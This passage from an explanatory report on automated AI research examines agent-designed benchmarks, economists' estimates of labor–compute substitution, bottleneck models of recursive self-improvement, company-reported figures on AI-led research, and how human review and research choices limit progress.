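| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Without detailed direction, ten rounds of revision left the benchmark nearly useless for telling strong models apart. Human advice partway through also helped. When work on a benchmark about hidden training bugs stalled after five rounds, Li and colleagues continued it both with and without three instructions from people. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the version made with the instructions and 88.1 on the version made without them.

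Here, a vague sentence did little and a detailed specification changed the result a great deal. Anthropic found the reverse when agents searched for methods, where vague hints helped and detailed ideas didn't. If this contrast holds up, human direction is worth more when it goes into the test than into the method. The evidence is thin, because each condition was run only once, the detailed version added both instructions and sources, and the run without direction was on a different subject. Li and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve.

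The AI judges did catch faults that the scores couldn't reveal, such as answers leaked into files that the solving models could read. But the judges, like the creator, were Muse Spark 1.1, so they may have missed whatever the creator missed. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in an agent-designed metric would pass into all the later research that optimizes it. If the copies in the lying example replaced the 2,000 lies with their own test set, retraining might get a fair comparison, but every later result would depend on the copies' idea of what a lie looks like.

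## Data from AI companies on compute, labor and human attention

If the company in the lying example replaced its 2,000 lies with a test that treats detectors and retraining fairly, its 5,000 copies would still have to share 300 training runs, and somebody would still have to read what they find. The copies might make up for the shortage of runs by designing each one better, or they might spend most of their time waiting for chips. The outcome depends on how well research labor can replace compute, which economists have tried to estimate from AI companies' spending. The companies also report who chooses their research and what slows it down, but outsiders can check very little of this.

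### How far labor can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution (σ) measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. Labor and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute.

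Either could be true of AI research. A careful researcher may need one well-designed run to answer a question on which a careless one spends ten, and in that case labor replaces compute. But somebody eventually has to test the idea, and for that there may be no substitute. The usual formula covers both cases:

output = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labor and γ is the weight on compute. In this example, the weights are equal, K stays at 1, and L starts at 1. With σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to 2 / (1 + 1/L), so ten times the labor raises output 1.8-fold and unlimited labor only doubles it. With σ = 2, it becomes ((1 + √L) / 2)², and ten times the labor raises output 4.3-fold.

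| Labor, with compute fixed | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of a quarter instead of a half, unlimited labor at σ = 0.5 raises output fourfold.

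The columns differ much less at the amounts of AI labor that companies report now. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization in mid-August 2026. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, which is generous, OpenAI's research labor would be 4.1 times what its people supply. Output would then be 1.6 times as high at σ = 0.5 and 2.3 times as high at σ = 2. A company would struggle to see that difference in its own results. The difference would be obvious after a thousandfold increase in labor, but by then the company would already have reorganized its research around one assumption about σ or the other.

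### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data set has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If companies minimize their costs, the formula implies that

log(compute per employee) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + a constant

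so σ is the slope of a line through the data. The slope came out at 2.58. At that value, a halving of the price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much of it per employee, and labor and compute are strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts experiments instead of raw compute. They reasoned that an experiment may have to be nearly as large as a company's best models to be informative. If so, a company whose models take ten times as much compute to train needs ten times as much research compute to run the same number of useful experiments. They therefore divided research compute by training compute and estimated an elasticity of substitution of −0.10 between labor and these near-frontier experiments. The theory doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that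 extra labor adds nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

The two versions disagree because they use different prices for research. One uses the price of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it became cheaper, as one would expect if it could replace people. The other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because models grew faster than the price of compute fell. If companies spend a growing share of their money on experiments even as experiments become more expensive, they probably can't replace them with labor.

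Whitfill and Wu say the raw-compute version has somewhat better data. But if that version were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed the slope, and it did. In the paper, they don't choose between the versions.

The data are too weak to show which version is right. No company publishes its research compute year by year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio from one press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the near-frontier version, this assumes that the number of experiments never changed. It also means that training compute appears on both sides of the equation and drops out, leaving little except the relation between headcount and relative prices. The headcounts include operations and product staff. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong."

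The two versions stay far apart in checks that drop 2024, use only DeepMind's data or use only the years since 2020. But a different way of pricing compute lowers the raw-compute estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the complements side of 1. Being below 1 would hardly matter in practice, since with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 is a few hundredfold, but the drop shows that the estimate depends heavily on how one measures prices.

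Even a precise estimate would describe human researchers rather than AI ones, because the data end in 2024, when people still did nearly all the research. The formula also treats every unit of labor as the same. AI copies that think faster than people, or are better at getting information from small runs, might replace compute more easily than the extra staff of those years did.

The estimates also describe AI research in general, and alignment research may differ. The raw-compute version suits alignment problems that show up in small models, since each of Chen and colleagues' test runs needed one chip for half an hour. The near-frontier version fits better when a method works on small models but has no effect on a production model, as happened with one of the April study's best methods.

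### How much faster work speeds up progress

Estimates differ on how much AI must raise researchers' productivity to double a company's rate of progress. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling its overall rate of progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly 40-fold. The post is very skeptical of that estimate and guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough.

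These figures correspond to quite similar elasticities. With equal weights and fixed compute, output in the formula doubles with 40 times the labor if σ is about 0.51, and with five times the labor if σ is about 0.74. This calculation is only illustrative, because overall progress also depends on the size of training runs, and making people faster isn't the same as adding more of them. Still, a difference in σ far too small for Whitfill and Wu's data to detect can produce an eightfold disagreement about labor.

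### Labor, experiments and data as bottlenecks

Whitfill and Wu are also among the co-authors of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. The newer paper describes AI progress as a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The loop weakens when some input that AI can't replace fails to keep up. Three such inputs matter most here:

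- Human labor becomes the bottleneck if agents can do only some parts of research. The paper's example of what they might lack is taste. Each extra chip that runs agents is then worth less.
- Experiment compute becomes the bottleneck if more capable AI can't make up for a shortage of runs.
- Data becomes the bottleneck if good training examples run out. The paper also cites the opposite view, that most improvements in algorithms let a model learn more from the same data.

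The paper gives a simple example of a bottleneck within the research itself. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each using half of the compute, and AI makes only one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls to 55% of its original level, a 1.8-fold gain in efficiency. However efficient that process becomes, overall efficiency can at most double, which is the same case as the σ = 0.5 column. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains on problems where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, than on those where checking takes a lot of compute, such as designing a new network. They call the result a "growth spurt" because progress slows once the unimproved process uses most of the compute.

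A similar limit could apply in the lying example. If building detectors and deciding whether the test lies are realistic each take half the effort, and copies speed up only the building, the whole project can go at most twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is strong enough to keep speeding itself up without more chips or people. By their rough calculation, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Even using the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, which they think is very likely too high, they put the recent figure at about 9% per point, though it has been rising. A self-sustaining acceleration would leave less time to correct an early choice of research direction before a dangerous release.

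### How companies divide their compute

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and only about 10% into the final training runs that produce its released models. Other researchers have found similar ratios at Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models. These percentages leave out the compute that serves customers.

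This estimate and the press report behind Whitfill and Wu's assumption both concern OpenAI in 2024. In the estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, but in the press report, research spending was only a third of training spending. The two sources probably separate research from training differently, because many experiments are themselves training runs. The difference wouldn't bias Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the ratio of research to training compute had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

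Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending on the compute that runs AI researchers, as opposed to the compute for their experiments. They do quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the share itself. A 100-fold increase means it started at 1% or less, but it could now be anything from a tiny fraction to most of the total.

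The potential amount of AI labor is easier to estimate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough chips for running models to produce about 10 trillion tokens a day. AI agents in one benchmark used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. That implies 20 million researcher-days of work per day, which Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that AI systems match human experts, cost no more to run than today's systems, and use all of those chips for research, leaving none for customers. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so even the low end of 2 million would be hundreds of times as many, with no added chips for experiments. The last rows of the elasticity table would then apply, where output either doubles or grows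 more than a hundredfold.

None of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect separates safety research from other research, though that split would be the most useful figure for this question. An alignment team with 20% of a company's experiment compute might be able to test every direction when a team with 2% could not, as in the example with 40 directions. Teixeira and Wentworth's dispute about whether outsiders will have enough compute depends on similar figures. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, describes the outside evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies."

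### Who chooses the research now

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that people still decide what to work on. In a September 2026 statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said people also decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. The company says each researcher was running more experiments in mid-August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. Several teams have stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because agents now handle much of that work. If experiments per person are rising while people keep setting the priorities, each human decision now directs more experiments than it did a year earlier.

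In the same month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern," according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Such a system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads," meaning that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time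 spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated each one. It published the totals but not the list or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't see which tasks make up the 26%.

The index is weighted by time, and choosing a research direction takes few hours compared with carrying it out. If direction-setting took 5% of staff time, the index could reach 95% without Claude having chosen a single direction. A rising index therefore shows that labor is becoming more abundant, but it is weak evidence about whether people's choices of agenda have less effect.

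Anthropic's test of small research decisions is more relevant here. In sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, the company found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed AI models each session up to that moment and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

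But Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice was poor. In 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So the models may be useful for catching people's mistakes before they are good at replacing human judgment. These decisions were also about the next step within a project, such as what to check after a training run crashed, rather than which project to start.

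### Review as a limit

As agents wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became a new bottleneck. The company explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole process can get. Suppose a project takes 90 hours of building and 10 hours of checking. If agents build ten times as fast, the project takes 19 hours, about a fifth of the original time. Even if they build instantly, the 10 hours of checking remain.

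Anthropic handles part of its code review with an automated reviewer, a Claude model that reads every proposed change. The company tested it on past failures and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. Strong engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer is useful, though it would still have missed most of them. Anthropic also says that its staff, working with capable models, now produce far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

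Amdahl's law assumes that nothing can stand in for the slow part. Tadepalli's model relaxes this. It divides research into many small tasks, some of which copies can do and some of which only people can do, and it lets more of one kind partly make up for less of another. However many copies there are, research output can't exceed

(1 / share of work only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

times what the people would produce alone. In this formula σ is the elasticity between research tasks, not between labor and experiments. Tadepalli's baseline is 0.61, which comes from a model of economic growth, and similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67. At σ = 0 the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

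| Share of work only people can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 74% | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 5 | 62 |
| 5% | 20 | about 2,200 |

The 74% row is based on reading Anthropic's 26% as the share of the work that copies can do. This is a loose reading, because Claude also helps with much of the rest. At that level, even millions of copies can at most roughly double output. If people only choose directions and judge results, and these tasks make up 5% of the work, the ceiling is between 20-fold and about 2,200-fold. People would then be far more productive and still control the agenda.

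Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of experiment compute, so these ceilings are probably too high for a company short of chips. The elasticity also comes from studies of capital and labor across whole economies, which may be a poor guide to AI research.

### What scarcity does to the value of a choice

Better judgment about research directions gets more information out of each experiment. Doubling that information has the same effect as doubling compute in the formula for labor and compute, so one can calculate the value of better judgment as labor becomes more abundant.

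| Labor | Gain from doubling the value of each experiment, σ = 0.5 | The same gain, σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting level | 33% | 46% |
| 10 times | 83% | 21% |
| 100 times | 98% | 8% |

If labor and compute are complements, choosing experiments well becomes more valuable as labor gets cheaper, and nearly doubles output when there is a hundred times as much labor. If they are substitutes, the percentage gain from choosing well shrinks toward zero, because AI copies can make up for poor choices by doing more work on each experiment. The absolute gain rises in both cases, since 8% of a much larger output is more than 46% of the original output.

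A similar argument applies to review. If copies produce 1,000 write-ups a week and the four people in the lying example can read only 20, whoever picks those 20 strongly influences what the company does next.

People don't necessarily have to do the picking, since the preference models that Foster and colleagues tested avoided many experiments by choosing among candidate programs. Choices from 2026 will keep their effect until 2028 only if the way the company divides its scarce runs and reading time depends on what it did earlier. That could easily happen, because the company already has its detector software, and people who have worked on detectors for two years can read a detector write-up in ten minutes. A write-up on cross-examination might take them an afternoon. A company that is short of chips and time will then keep favoring detectors without anyone having decided that it should.

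### If experiments get cheaper

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and list four ways in which research could get around them:

- Researchers could get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.
- Software progress could make each experiment cheaper.
- Research could move toward approaches that need less compute.
- Some improvements to algorithms need no experiments at all.

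Cheaper runs could make early choices matter much less. In the lying example, giving each of the three approaches 50 tuning runs uses half of the company's 300. If runs become ten times cheaper, the same budget covers 3,000, and these trials use only 5% of them. The company then has little reason to let the 2026 choice decide which approaches get tested, and its past investment in detectors matters much less.

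It is uncertain whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but other improvements show up only at scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, gives large gains at high training compute and relatively small ones at low compute, so researchers who tested it only on small runs could have badly underrated it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. If that is right, a search confined to small models will miss some of the improvements that matter for the largest.

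Better software may also fail to increase the number of experiments a company can run. If software progress lets a company train the same model with a tenth of the compute, it could run ten times as many experiments on models of that size, but it will probably use the savings to build a much larger model. If experiments have to be close to the size of the newest model, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their near-frontier estimate, the company can then run no more of them than before. This assumption seems most likely to hold for alignment failures that appear only in the most capable models, and least likely for well-studied ones such as sycophancy, which Chen and colleagues could work on using small models.

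Cheaper experiments can also worsen the shortage of human attention. With 3,000 runs, the copies bring the four people ten times as many results, but the people read no faster. This hardly matters where a reliable score exists, because a program can rank the results and people need to look at only the best few. Without such a score, most of the extra results will go unread, and the company will depend even more on how it chooses which ones people see.
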